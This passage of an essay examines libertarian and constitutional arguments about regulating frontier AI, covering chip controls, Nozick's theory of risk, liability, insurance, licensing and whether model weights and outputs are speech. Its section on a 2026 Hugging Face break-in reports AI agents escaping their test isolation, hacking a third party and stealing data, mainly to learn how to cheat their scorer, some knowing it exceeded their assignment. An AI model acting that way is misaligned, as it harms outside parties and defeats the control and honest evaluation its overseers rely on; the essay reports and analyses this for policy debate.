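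The comparison with uranium fits the uses of chips badly. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, while a weapon typically needs around 90 per cent, so an inspector can learn a good deal about what the material is for by measuring its enrichment. An H100 looks the same whether its owner is forecasting storms or training a model to break into banks. Critics add that chips, unlike uranium, are used by everyone and for everything. This point is stronger about use than about possession, since someone can use a chatbot without owning an H100, just as a household can run on nuclear power without handling uranium. But a power company can supply electricity without knowing what its customers do with it, whereas officials who want to know what a chip is for may have to look at the work it is doing.

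Medicines are a better comparison for the paperwork, since both products have many legitimate uses and the law tracks each from factory to buyer. The medicine rules are harsher in one respect, because they record individual patients, while Plan A's chip register would stop at companies. The chip controls are potentially harsher in another, because a chip, unlike a pill, could be switched off after it is sold.

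Printing presses are like chips in the respect libertarians care about most, because people use them to produce expression. They also show that the four properties of chips make control easy but not harmless. In 1637 the Star Chamber, an English royal court, limited the country's master printers to about 20 outside the two universities, and forbade carpenters and smiths to make a press without notifying the printers' guild. This seemed a good way to control books because presses were bulky, countable and made by a few craftsmen. But the decree also required official approval of what printers published, which a chip rule based only on computing power does not.

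Encryption, the use of codes to keep messages private, is mostly a poor comparison for chips. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption software, and people copied it abroad anyway. Controls on algorithms and weights could fail the same way, because people can copy them just as easily. But the comparison fits Plan A's remote switches. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held the keys to unlock them. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the part that gave the government access, and few people bought the product. A switch that can halt most of the world's AI chips would attract far more capable attackers, and an intruder who obtained the keys could also halt the chips.

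## Libertarian grounds for some limits

Even strict libertarians let the state stop someone who is about to attack another person. It is harder to say whether the state may stop an activity that will probably hurt nobody but could hurt a great many people who never agreed to the risk. The philosopher Robert Nozick addressed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), one of the best-known defences of a minimal state, and his answer allows more restraint than his reputation suggests.

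### Nozick on risk

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He asks why a society should forbid such crossings instead of allowing them whenever the person crossing pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if nothing had happened. One reason he gives for forbidding them is fear. If a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay for it in full, you will still spend the month afraid. Also, no amount of money can compensate for some injuries, and the person who causes an injury may not have the money to pay for it.

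On the other hand, a society that forbade every crossing without prior consent would bring ordinary life to a halt, since a driver cannot ask everyone he might hit. For an act that only risks a crossing, Nozick lists three possible rules:

- Forbid the act, and punish anyone who does it even if it turns out to hurt nobody.
- Allow the act if the person compensates whoever is actually hurt.
- Allow the act if the person compensates everyone who faces the risk, hurt or not.

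He found no formula for choosing between them. Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and forbidding anything above a fixed amount would rule out almost everything people do. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the fixed amount would have to be about a penny.

Nozick was more certain about what is owed to the people a ban restricts. Under his "principle of compensation", those who forbid a risky act to make themselves safer must compensate the people they disadvantage. His example is an epileptic whom the law forbids to drive, and who must now pay for taxis even though he might have driven all his life without an accident. By contrast, people who live near a factory owe its owner nothing for stopping him from using an unusually dangerous process, because he can still earn a living in the ways open to everyone else.

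The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) summarises how Nozick used this principle to argue that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He imagined a society without a state, in which people hire private agencies to protect them. The largest agency could become a minimal state by forbidding outsiders to use dangerous methods to enforce their own rights, provided that it compensated them.

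### A training run in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a training run has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people in the United States. When American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million a death, the disaster would be a loss of $10 trillion, and a one in 10,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $1 billion.

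If the developer has to compensate only actual victims, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of owing $10 trillion and otherwise owes nothing. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of the $10 trillion, so its expected payment is $100 million. If it expects to earn $500 million from the run, it gains by going ahead, even though the expected harm is $1 billion.

If the developer has to compensate everyone at risk, it must pay 340 million people about $3 each, or $1 billion in all, and the run no longer makes financial sense. Nozick thought paying people in advance might be the next best thing when the possible harm is death, since nobody can compensate the dead. But he expected working out and making such payments to be enormously expensive. Some people would also refuse to accept a risk of death for $3.

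If the state forbids the training run, Nozick's principle probably doesn't entitle the developer to compensation. Like the factory owner, the developer has lost its most profitable option but can still do business. A student forbidden to use a powerful home computer would have a better claim, closer to the epileptic's, because nearly everyone uses computers. By Nozick's reasoning, limits on the largest training runs are therefore much easier to justify than limits on home computing. Registering chips is a smaller imposition than either limit.

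The result depends on a probability that nobody knows. At one in a million, the expected loss is 3 cents a person, and at one in 100 it is about $300.

### "The sky is the limit"

The economist Murray Rothbard, who thought no state could be legitimate, rejected Nozick's approach. He objected that once people may use force against merely risky activities, "the sky is the limit" (quoted in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren, 2026).

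Simple arithmetic supports Rothbard's view. In a world of 8 billion people, a technology with a one in a billion chance of causing human extinction has an expected death toll of eight. A regulator who forbade everything with eight expected deaths could forbid almost anything by citing an estimate that nobody can check. Nick Bostrom, who devised the "freedom tag" scenario, has argued that constant worldwide surveillance would be necessary if a discovery let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with easily available materials. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* rejects such surveillance even assuming that discoveries of this kind exist.

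Warren sharpens the objection by distinguishing attacking someone from raising the chance of an attack. A householder may stop an armed robber at the door without knowing whether the gun is loaded, because the robber has begun an aggressive act. But nobody may use force against known robbers for meeting over pizza, even if the meeting makes a robbery more likely. Warren also objects that Nozick would let the dominant agency forbid methods simply because it did not know how risky they were. Rabinowitz had earlier called Nozick's solution for risky but non-aggressive acts "radically mistaken" in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1978).

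Warren's distinction favours AI developers, since training a model is not an attack on anyone. But he admits in a footnote that it does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments. A training run that could go badly wrong is much like a dangerous experiment, so the distinction is weakest for the training runs that matter most here. Warren also notes that natural-rights theorists disagree about whether rights can be overridden when a catastrophe is imminent, and Nozick left that question open.

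Nozick's principle restrains people who want to ban something, because they must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. They will support a ban only if their safety is worth more to them than the compensation costs. This protects ordinary computer users better than it protects a large AI developer, who would probably get no compensation. To resist a ban based on imaginary risks, the developer would have to rely mainly on demanding evidence.

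### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some evidence emerged in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of several models' hacking skills, run with weaker safeguards than the company's public products have. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, away from the internet and from one another. The agents got round both restrictions, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others, and obtained some private data and login details. OpenAI did not intend to release the model most responsible.

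Investigators from two AI-safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat it. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway.

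Hugging Face had not agreed to any of this. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. By OpenAI's account, one of its teams had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp their significance.

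The break-in, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", is good evidence that agents can attack a third party without a human telling them to, so lawmakers who plan for such attacks would no longer be speculating. It is much weaker evidence that agents could cause a disaster that kills a million people. OpenAI could pay for the known damage, but a company that could not pay would raise a different problem.

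### Ball's one exception

Dean Ball makes that problem part of his case in the essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*. He opposes AI regulation, including pauses, bans and rules against algorithmic discrimination, with one exception. He thinks the state should help manage the risk of people using advanced AI to cause a catastrophe.

Ball gives four reasons in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The first, which he calls obvious, is that mass death and destruction are very bad. He adds that national defence is one of the main reasons for having a state, and that companies have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. In his example, someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic, which Ball values at $800 billion, would go bankrupt long before it had paid for it all. Once the damage exceeds what a company can pay, a larger disaster costs it no more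 than a smaller one. A higher valuation would not solve this. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites a report that Anthropic may go public at a valuation near $2 trillion, which is only two-fifths of the damage in Ball's example.

Ball thinks his last reason, that the state will step in anyway, may be the most important. He argues that libertarians who deny the danger gain a little time at best and lose the chance to limit what the state does. He quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wants methods that give governments "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control".

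Ball's exception covers human misuse but not the possibility that an AI will itself want to kill or enslave people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it fairly unlikely that a superintelligence would become humanity's enemy. The Hugging Face break-in fits neither category, because no human misused the models and the agents were trying to get a passing score. But Ball's economic argument supports a broader exception that includes accidents, since the damage can exceed the company's value whether or not a criminal caused it.

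After publishing the essay, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He now has a professional interest in which rules lawmakers choose.

### Liability after the harm

Libertarians who accept some restraint generally want the least intrusive kind that works. The mildest is liability, which lets a developer do as it likes but makes it pay for the damage. Victims usually have to show that the developer's carelessness caused their loss, but under strict liability they don't have to prove carelessness. Either way, officials don't have to predict which models will be dangerous.

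Liability suits an incident like the one at Hugging Face, with a known victim and a defendant who can pay. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control a model. The main American law against hacking fits less well because it requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended the break-in. A negligence claim may be easier next time. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* expects the next company to have more trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen the harm.

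Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, according to Mondaq. Once OpenAI's role was known, Hugging Face's chief executive demanded, outside court, full records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. In late July, The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither.

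Liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. In the training-run example, victims would bear 90 per cent of the loss. No one could recover anything if the disaster also destroyed the company or the courts, or killed everyone with a claim. Common Dreams adds that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, because the state grants them limited liability. This is awkward for libertarians who want to leave catastrophic risk to the market, since a legal privilege already shifts some of that risk from investors to strangers.

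The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should charge extra damages for small accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose that the expected loss from a disaster is $1 billion per training run, and that one run in ten causes a minor accident of the same kind. If courts charged $10 billion for each minor accident, developers would pay an average of $1 billion per run, equal to the expected loss. They would then have a reason to be careful before the disaster happened. But juries would have to estimate the probability of something that had not happened, which is what Rothbard feared officials would do. The method also fails if the first serious accident is the disaster itself. Ball, who objects to judges and juries second-guessing the design of algorithms, would probably dislike Weil's proposal.

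### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance requires a developer to show in advance that someone can pay for any harm it causes. The insurer charges more for dangerous practices, so the developer has a reason to improve them before anything goes wrong. Nozick recognised that people who take risks without money or insurance expose others to uncompensated losses, but also that punishing them when they have hurt nobody fits badly with a presumption in favour of liberty.

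Insurers would have little experience to help them price the risk. If the imaginary training run could cause a $10 trillion loss, a premium that just covered the expected loss would be $1 billion if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, but $100 billion if it were one in 100. Claims could also arrive all at once, because thousands of businesses may depend on the same model. Clyde & Co notes that insurers still have to consider whether to treat a break-in by an AI model as an ordinary cyber event. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital in total, so they could not cover a $10 trillion loss at any price.

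Nuclear power ran into the same limit in the 1950s, when American insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage per reactor. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 made operators of large reactors buy the available insurance, promised another $500 million of public money, and capped the operators' total liability. Congress later replaced most of the public money with a fund to which reactor owners contribute after a serious accident, but kept a cap. Many libertarians call the cap a subsidy, because it leaves a reactor's neighbours with part of the risk. Requiring AI companies to buy insurance could lead to a similar cap if insurers refused to cover the largest losses.

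### Private auditors with a public charter

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes putting private bodies between the state and AI companies. The government would authorise and oversee these bodies, which would certify developers who chose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several such bodies could try different methods.

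The protection from lawsuits is hard to justify on Nozick's principles. If a criminal used a certified model to harm someone, the victim would lose a claim against the developer that he never agreed to give up. Developers could pay into a compensation fund instead, but a large enough disaster would exhaust the fund as well. The protection would at least not cover accidents that no customer caused, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

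METR's investigation shows how much a voluntary auditor can depend on the company it audits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The report says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the text points out. METR stands by its findings, but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions in drafting the report.

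METR's work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, OpenAI's planned remedies or the earlier incidents during training. A court or an insurer would want to know about all of these before deciding whether OpenAI had been careless. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes, which would take deep access and perhaps weeks or months. A public charter could give auditors a right to that access, so they would no longer need an invitation. But the state would then be forcing companies to admit them, at least if certification were compulsory.

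### A narrow statute

A statute can forbid dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt, so it can work even when the damage would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. Congress could name a few dangers, such as attacks on hospitals' computers or help with biological weapons, require tests for each, and let a court stop a developer whose model failed. Courts could still handle smaller losses through ordinary liability, which would give Congress less reason to extend the statute to cover them. Cato's Londono supports light-touch legislation.

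The statute would fail if the tests missed the danger or came too late. A law that applied only to a model's release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during internal testing. A law that covered internal testing might have prevented it, but officials would need to know much more about what companies do in private. An American statute would also do little about developers abroad.

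A Common Dreams article proposes much more than a narrow law. Frontier developers would need a federal licence before selling shares to the public, with insurance and compensation funds in proportion to plausible harms. Executives would be personally liable if they certified a model as safe without due care. The article says no administration should use the licence to extract favours from companies, but libertarians expect officials to use it that way.

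Even in a narrow statute, Congress would have to decide how much risk is too much, a question Nozick failed to resolve. It could at least make its answer easier to challenge by requiring the government to produce test results in court and by having the law expire unless legislators voted to renew it.

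## Does restricting a model restrict speech?

Courts could strike down even a very narrow federal statute on dangerous models if they decided that it restricted speech. Critics who expect this often rely on the slogan "code is speech", which comes from 1990s lawsuits over encryption. Those lawsuits were about programs that people had written for others to read. AI developers write such programs too, but most proposed controls apply to a model's weights or its answers. The law might protect programs, weights or answers without protecting the other two.

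### The encryption cases

Programmers write source code in languages that trained people can read. Software translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. In the 1990s, Americans needed a licence to export source code for strong encryption, and publishing it on the internet counted as exporting it (ACLU of Ohio, *Junger v. Daley*).

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or the academic paper describing it, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). Bernstein sued and won. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld his victory by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers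 use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. Judge Fletcher, who wrote the opinion, called the export rules a "prepublication licensing scheme", which made them a prior restraint.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post an encryption program on his course website to show how computers work, according to *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (2001), a note in the Harvard Law Review. Officials told him he could print the program in a textbook but needed a licence to export it electronically, American Journalism Review's *First Amendment Watch* reports. Both versions would teach a reader the same things, but only the electronic one was ready to run.

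A district judge ruled against Junger in 1998, saying that encryption code performs a task and does not communicate ideas. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it chose intermediate scrutiny because the export rules were aimed at what the code could do. The Commerce Department had just loosened the rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they met that standard.

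Film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, under a 1998 copyright law after he posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against distributing it. The judges reasoned that a program can act as soon as someone runs it, whereas a recipe does nothing until someone reads it and decides to cook. They treated the order as a restriction on what the program does, with only an incidental effect on speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny.

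### Why the slogan claims too much

The encryption cases are weaker precedents than the slogan suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back in April 2000 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Other judges still cite the opinion, but it is not binding. Junger's victory binds federal courts in only four states. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

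Corley's case also shows that someone can persuade a court that code is speech and still lose. In a 2022 challenge to the same copyright law, the government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, but won because the appeals court in Washington held that the law targeted the code's function. Mark and Scher list other software publishers who lost, including an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor and people who distributed files for making untraceable guns.

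Rozenshtein thinks Bernstein's case established only that being code does not prevent something from being speech. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to the Junger ruling, that if a thing counted as speech because it conveyed information about itself, everything would be speech. In Kerr's examples, handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, and robbing a bank is the most instructive lesson in bank robbery.

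The cases do help anyone who wants to publish AI research. Engineers write and discuss training algorithms in languages such as Python, so Mark and Scher expect courts to protect these algorithms much as the judges protected Snuffle. Mark and Scher favour controls on dangerous AI, but warn that a law classifying AI research as secret would lead to prior restraints of the kind the Supreme Court refused in the Pentagon Papers case.

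Courts rarely block publication in advance, but in 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Hydrogen bombs had already been exploded by then, so officials could point to a demonstrated danger. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for banning publication because of a speculative danger, even an existential one.

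### Numbers that nobody can read

Weights are harder to compare with Snuffle, because no programmer wrote them and nobody can read them. Printed at 3,000 numbers a page, a model with 70 billion weights would fill about 23 million pages. A program produces an answer by converting the user's words into numbers and combining them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. It then picks one of these words or parts and repeats the process.

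Rozenshtein concludes that publishing weights is not generally protected speech. He argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, but use weights mainly to make a computer do something. Even an expert cannot tell what a list of weights means without running the model or analysing it with other software. To the objection that weights resemble scientific data, such as seismograph readings, which are also unreadable, he replies that people rarely use weights to describe anything.

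Mark and Scher agree, and liken weights to object code. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion and classify spreading weights as conduct.

The Abundance Institute, whose staff defend the right to compute, draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. In *Public Interest Comment*, the institute's submission to a federal inquiry on open-weight models, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) argue that object code is protected and that weights must therefore be too. They quote a comparison between object code and the punched roll of a player piano, which carries music even though it instructs an instrument rather than a musician.

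The quotation comes from the district judge's 1996 ruling in Bernstein's case. On appeal, the panel expressly limited its decision to source code and left object code undecided. Mark and Scher overstate that limit when they say the panel denied that object code was protected. The player piano is still a good example of speech in a form no human reads. But unlike a piano roll, which plays the tune its maker chose, a model gives answers that its developer has never seen.

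The lawyer Michel Paradis makes a stronger case for protecting weights in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates a model's weights from the algorithms that use them. He regards the algorithms as instructions, which courts let governments regulate under intermediate scrutiny, and the weights as data that encode a large body of human writing selected by the developer. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts will give very different answers from one trained only on those of MSNBC, its liberal rival. He concludes that weights are "pure speech", so restrictions on creating or publishing them must survive strict scrutiny.

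Paradis also rejects readability as a test of whether speech is protected. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc, but the government could not ban a song because somebody had stored it that way. He asks at what point encoding speech in a model removes its protection. His opponents have no exact answer, and Rozenshtein admits that the line between speech and function is blurred.

A listener who plays a disc hears the song the musician recorded, whereas someone who runs a language model usually gets new text, although models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. Paradis accepts that weights are much further removed from the original than an ordinary recording is, but denies that this matters under existing law. He is right that being unreadable does not disqualify weights as speech, but Rozenshtein better explains why most people download them, which is to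 run the model.

Rozenshtein makes an exception that could matter more than his general rule. He thinks a video game's object code is not itself protected, but that a ban on selling the game would violate players' rights. A ban on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He thinks this will rarely happen, because most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. This reasoning is weaker for a researcher who wants to alter a model, or a lawyer who cannot send a client's secrets to another company. Their claim depends on whether the First Amendment protects the use of a model, which in turn depends on whether it protects the model's answers.

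### Words without a speaker

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) consider whether restricting a model would violate the rights of its creators, of people who read its answers, or of people who use it to write. They do not claim that the AI system itself has rights. They think the readers have the strongest claim. The creators' claim is the hardest to support, they say, because a developer cannot predict most of what its model will write. Developers also claim a right of editorial control, based on the Supreme Court's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

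The right to receive information is well established. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for TechFreedom, traces it through several Supreme Court cases:

- In 1943 the Court struck down an Ohio town's ban on delivering leaflets from door to door, saying that each householder should decide what to accept.
- In 1959 it overturned the conviction of a bookseller for stocking an obscene book that the law did not require him to know was obscene. If booksellers had to answer for every page on their shelves, they would stock fewer books and the public would have less to read.
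- In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) it struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.
- In 1969 it held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home.

Barthold argues that if Americans may read foreign propaganda, they must also be free to read what a chatbot writes. He adds that regulating developers would not avoid the problem, because the bookseller's case shows that a burden on the supplier can censor the reader. Volokh and colleagues point out that Americans have a right to read foreign governments and dead authors, even though neither may have constitutional rights. They give the example of a hypothetical state law against AI answers that criticise the government, which would keep voters from arguments they might find persuasive, regardless of who or what wrote them.

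In *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025), a law lecturer and two AI researchers argue that a language model's output contains no speech for a reader to receive. They argue that the First Amendment protects a black armband because somebody wears it to convey a message, but doesn't protect scraps of black cloth on a factory floor, even if a visitor is moved by them. They say that a language model intends nothing and its developer doesn't intend any particular answer, so nobody is speaking and the reader has no right to listen. They accept that a user who publishes a chatbot's answer is speaking, but they distinguish publishing the answer from generating it.

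Humans wrote all the material at issue in the cases Barthold lists, as he acknowledges for *Lamont*. The cases therefore do not settle whether the right to receive information depends on a speaker's intention or on the value of the words to the reader. Barthold can cite opinions that treat access to information as valuable in itself, but Atkinson and colleagues can answer that no binding American precedent protects something made without significant human intention.

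The comparison to scraps of cloth is also imperfect, because nobody makes scraps for people to read, whereas developers design chatbots to produce text that people will understand. Atkinson and colleagues support their argument with a list of things that models could not do well, such as inventing anything significant or adapting to new problems. A constitutional rule based on such a list would need frequent revision, so their point about intention is sounder.

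Courts have protected people who film the police because filming helps them speak later, and Volokh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people who use a chatbot to draft an article. Atkinson and colleagues reply that a person with a camera knows roughly what it will record, while a person using a chatbot does not know what the chatbot will write. They add that nobody has a right to the best possible writing tool. That argument may hold for a general rule on computers, but the paper-and-ink ruling suggests that the government may not single out a tool of expression for special burdens.

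Atkinson and colleagues would still limit the government's power to restrict AI answers, because those answers influence what people later say. They suggest a weak form of intermediate scrutiny. A ban on chatbots criticising the government would probably fail that test too, since officials have no legitimate interest in protecting themselves from criticism. The choice of theory would matter more for a law that stopped chatbots from giving medical advice, because the government could give a plausible reason that might satisfy the weak test but not strict scrutiny.

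The mother of a teenager who had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot sued its maker, Character Technologies, which argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In an early ruling in 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case on that basis. She wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Barthold thinks she ignored both the reader's rights and the human choices behind the model. The decision shows that judges may not take the protection of AI answers for granted, but the parties later settled and no appeals court reviewed it.

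### Three rules in court

These arguments lead to different results for different controls. Suppose an American company trains a language model called Heron with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and tests show that Heron can help an unskilled person attack a hospital's computers. A judge reviewing a restriction on Heron would ask roughly these questions:

1. Does the rule burden anybody's expression?
2. Does the rule depend on what is expressed, or on something else, such as the size of the model?
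3. Must an official give permission first?
4. Does the danger justify the burden, under the test that follows from the earlier answers?

#### A ban on publishing weights

If Rozenshtein is right, a congressional ban on publishing the weights of any language model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would burden little expression, apart from that of people who need their own copy of the model. Paradis's view implies that the ban would burden speech directly. A judge could avoid the question by assuming that the First Amendment applies and asking whether the ban would still be constitutional.

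A court that followed *Corley* would apply intermediate scrutiny, because the limit depends on a number of operations and not on anything Heron says. Paradis would insist on strict scrutiny, because he compares limiting a model's size to limiting the resolution of photographs.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show that the harm is real and that the ban would reduce it. The tests on Heron would be good evidence. The company could still offer Heron through its own servers and publish papers about it, so other ways of communicating would remain open. The government would probably win in Heron's case. It would probably also win against a developer who published the weights as a protest, as it did against the man who burned his draft card.

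The ban would be easier to challenge if the developer of another large model could show that its model was harmless, or if a foreign company had already published one as capable as Heron. Congress could meet the first objection by banning only models that explain how to attack computers. That rule would fit the danger better, but it would depend on what a model writes, so it could face strict scrutiny, a harder test than the one for the broader ban.

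Governments sometimes pass that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving listed terrorist groups any training, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the ruling would support controls on models that could help people make biological weapons, though less clearly on models that might escape human control. The comparison is imperfect because the Court stressed that Americans could still speak independently about those groups, whereas a ban on publishing weights would stop a developer from releasing them to anyone.

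#### A licence to train

The second rule requires a licence before any training run above 10²⁶ operations. When the company applies, Heron does not yet exist and has produced no text. The company could argue that choosing the training text is expressive, or that the threshold singles out makers of language models as Minnesota's tax singled out newspapers. A judge would probably care most about what the company had to prove to get the licence.

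If a licence only required a developer to report the size of a training run and show that the model's weights were secure against theft, it would resemble the building permit that a newspaper needs for a new printing works. Such a permit is not usually considered censorship as long as the inspector checks the wiring and not the articles. A court would probably uphold the licence as ordinary economic regulation or under intermediate scrutiny.

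If officials could refuse a licence because they disliked the model's likely output, they would be closer to censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that a state board approve films before cinemas showed them. Mark and Scher draw on this and later cases to list the safeguards a licensing system for speech needs: clear standards, a quick decision, review by a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. In 2002 the Court excused a Chicago permit system for park events from most of the *Freedman* procedures because permits did not depend on what people would say there, but the Court still required clear standards.

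If a court treated models as speech, an agency that could refuse any training run "contrary to the public interest", with no deadline, would probably lose. It would have a much better chance if it had to decide within 30 days and could refuse only a developer whose earlier models had failed a published test for helping with cyberattacks. A developer could still argue that such a test depends on content. Mark and Scher accept that a court might agree and apply strict scrutiny, but they expect a carefully drafted licensing law to survive. Atkinson and colleagues warn that licensing could count as a prior restraint if courts treated models as speech.

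#### An order barring some users

The third rule is an order that bars foreign nationals from using Heron on the company's servers, like the June 2026 order against Anthropic. It does not restrict the weights, so the argument has to rest on users' rights to receive answers and to write with Heron's help. If Atkinson and colleagues are right, those rights are weak at best.

Otherwise the result depends on who the users are. Foreigners living abroad have little protection under the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court has recognised since 1945 that foreigners living in the United States have freedom of speech. Americans also have a claim if the company can't check nationality and so shuts Heron off for everyone, as Anthropic did with its models.

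Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to an order based on nationality and national security, because such an order does not depend on what Heron says. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court assumed that this test applied and still struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, because it shut them out of too much of modern public life. But in January 2025 the Court used the same test to uphold a law that would shut down TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The app had about 170 million American users, but the justices accepted Congress's fear that China would collect those users' data. Barthold considers the TikTok ruling a mistake.

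The government's position would be strongest if the order covered only users abroad and other models remained available. It would be weaker if the order shut out foreign residents for months on evidence that officials kept secret. The case against TikTok rested on a statute passed by Congress, while the June order rested on export rules not written for AI. The government's position would be much weaker if a company could show that officials were punishing it for its opinions, because courts treat retaliation for speech as a violation in itself.

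A judge might never decide whether the order restricts speech. Courts prefer to avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, so the judge would first ask whether export law allowed the order. The government could also withdraw the order before a ruling. It loosened the encryption rules while Bernstein and Junger were in court, and the controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, far less time than an appeal usually takes.

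## May the state dictate how a model behaves?

Unlike an order barring foreigners from using a model, an alignment requirement changes the model's answers. Developers can therefore make a separate constitutional argument against such requirements, that shaping a model is a kind of editing and officials may not do an editor's job.

### Developers as editors

The argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove, rank or label users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a platform that chooses which posts to promote, label or block is compiling an expressive product, much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not interfere just because it prefers a different balance of opinion. Barthold, of TechFreedom,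 concedes that this explanation was not strictly necessary to the ruling, but says the justices meant it to guide the lower courts.

Barthold thinks AI developers make similar choices at several stages. They select the text a model learns from, which affects the opinions it tends to repeat. They then set the goals of later training and decide what the model should refuse. If these are editorial decisions, the state takes over the editing when it dictates them by law. He cites Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google, which then changed the system.

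Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more awkward example. In July 2025 xAI publicised an update telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and Grok soon began praising Hitler, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). The episode shows that a developer's instructions can change the opinions a model expresses in ways the developer may not foresee, whereas a newspaper editor can read an article before printing it.

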